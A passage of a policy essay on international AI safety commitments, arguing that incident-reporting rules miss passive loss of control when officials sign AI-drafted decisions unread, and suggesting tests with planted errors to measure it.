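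Incident reports have a similar gap. The Paris Call doesn't define an AI control incident, but the term most naturally covers a system that does something its operators didn't authorise. If loan officers approve the software's offers without reading them, the software is still doing what the bank wants, so there is no incident to report. Passive loss of control could therefore become extensive without producing an incident.

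The commitments also provide a weak basis for checking. The White House Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord requires an independent outside auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's board. The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

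The published versions of the Paris Call differ on whether verification is among the areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent areas. The Dutch version, dated a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies and adds "verification" to those areas, but describes no method of verification beyond the outside evaluations and reports.

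Guterres put the issue more strongly, saying on 23 November that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That could describe delegation to AI, or power passing to the companies that build it. He suggested a more modest starting point, in which countries would first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he repeated his call for limits on weapons, the clearest proposal by any of these leaders to restrict which decisions people may delegate.

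A better measure wouldn't remove the political obstacles. At a summit in India in February, the US delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that objects to global rules in principle won't change its mind because of a better measure. Measurement matters more to governments that would accept limits if they could trust others to keep them. Guterres had such trust in mind in September when he warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

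The reporting that governments already want could include some evidence about delegation. A near miss might include a wrong decision that AI drafted and an official signed, if a colleague caught it before it did harm. The standard format that the Paris signatories promised for evaluation results could include tests with planted errors. A benefits office in Norway and one in Canada could then compare how many bad drafts their staff let through, without first agreeing on what share of decisions people should keep.
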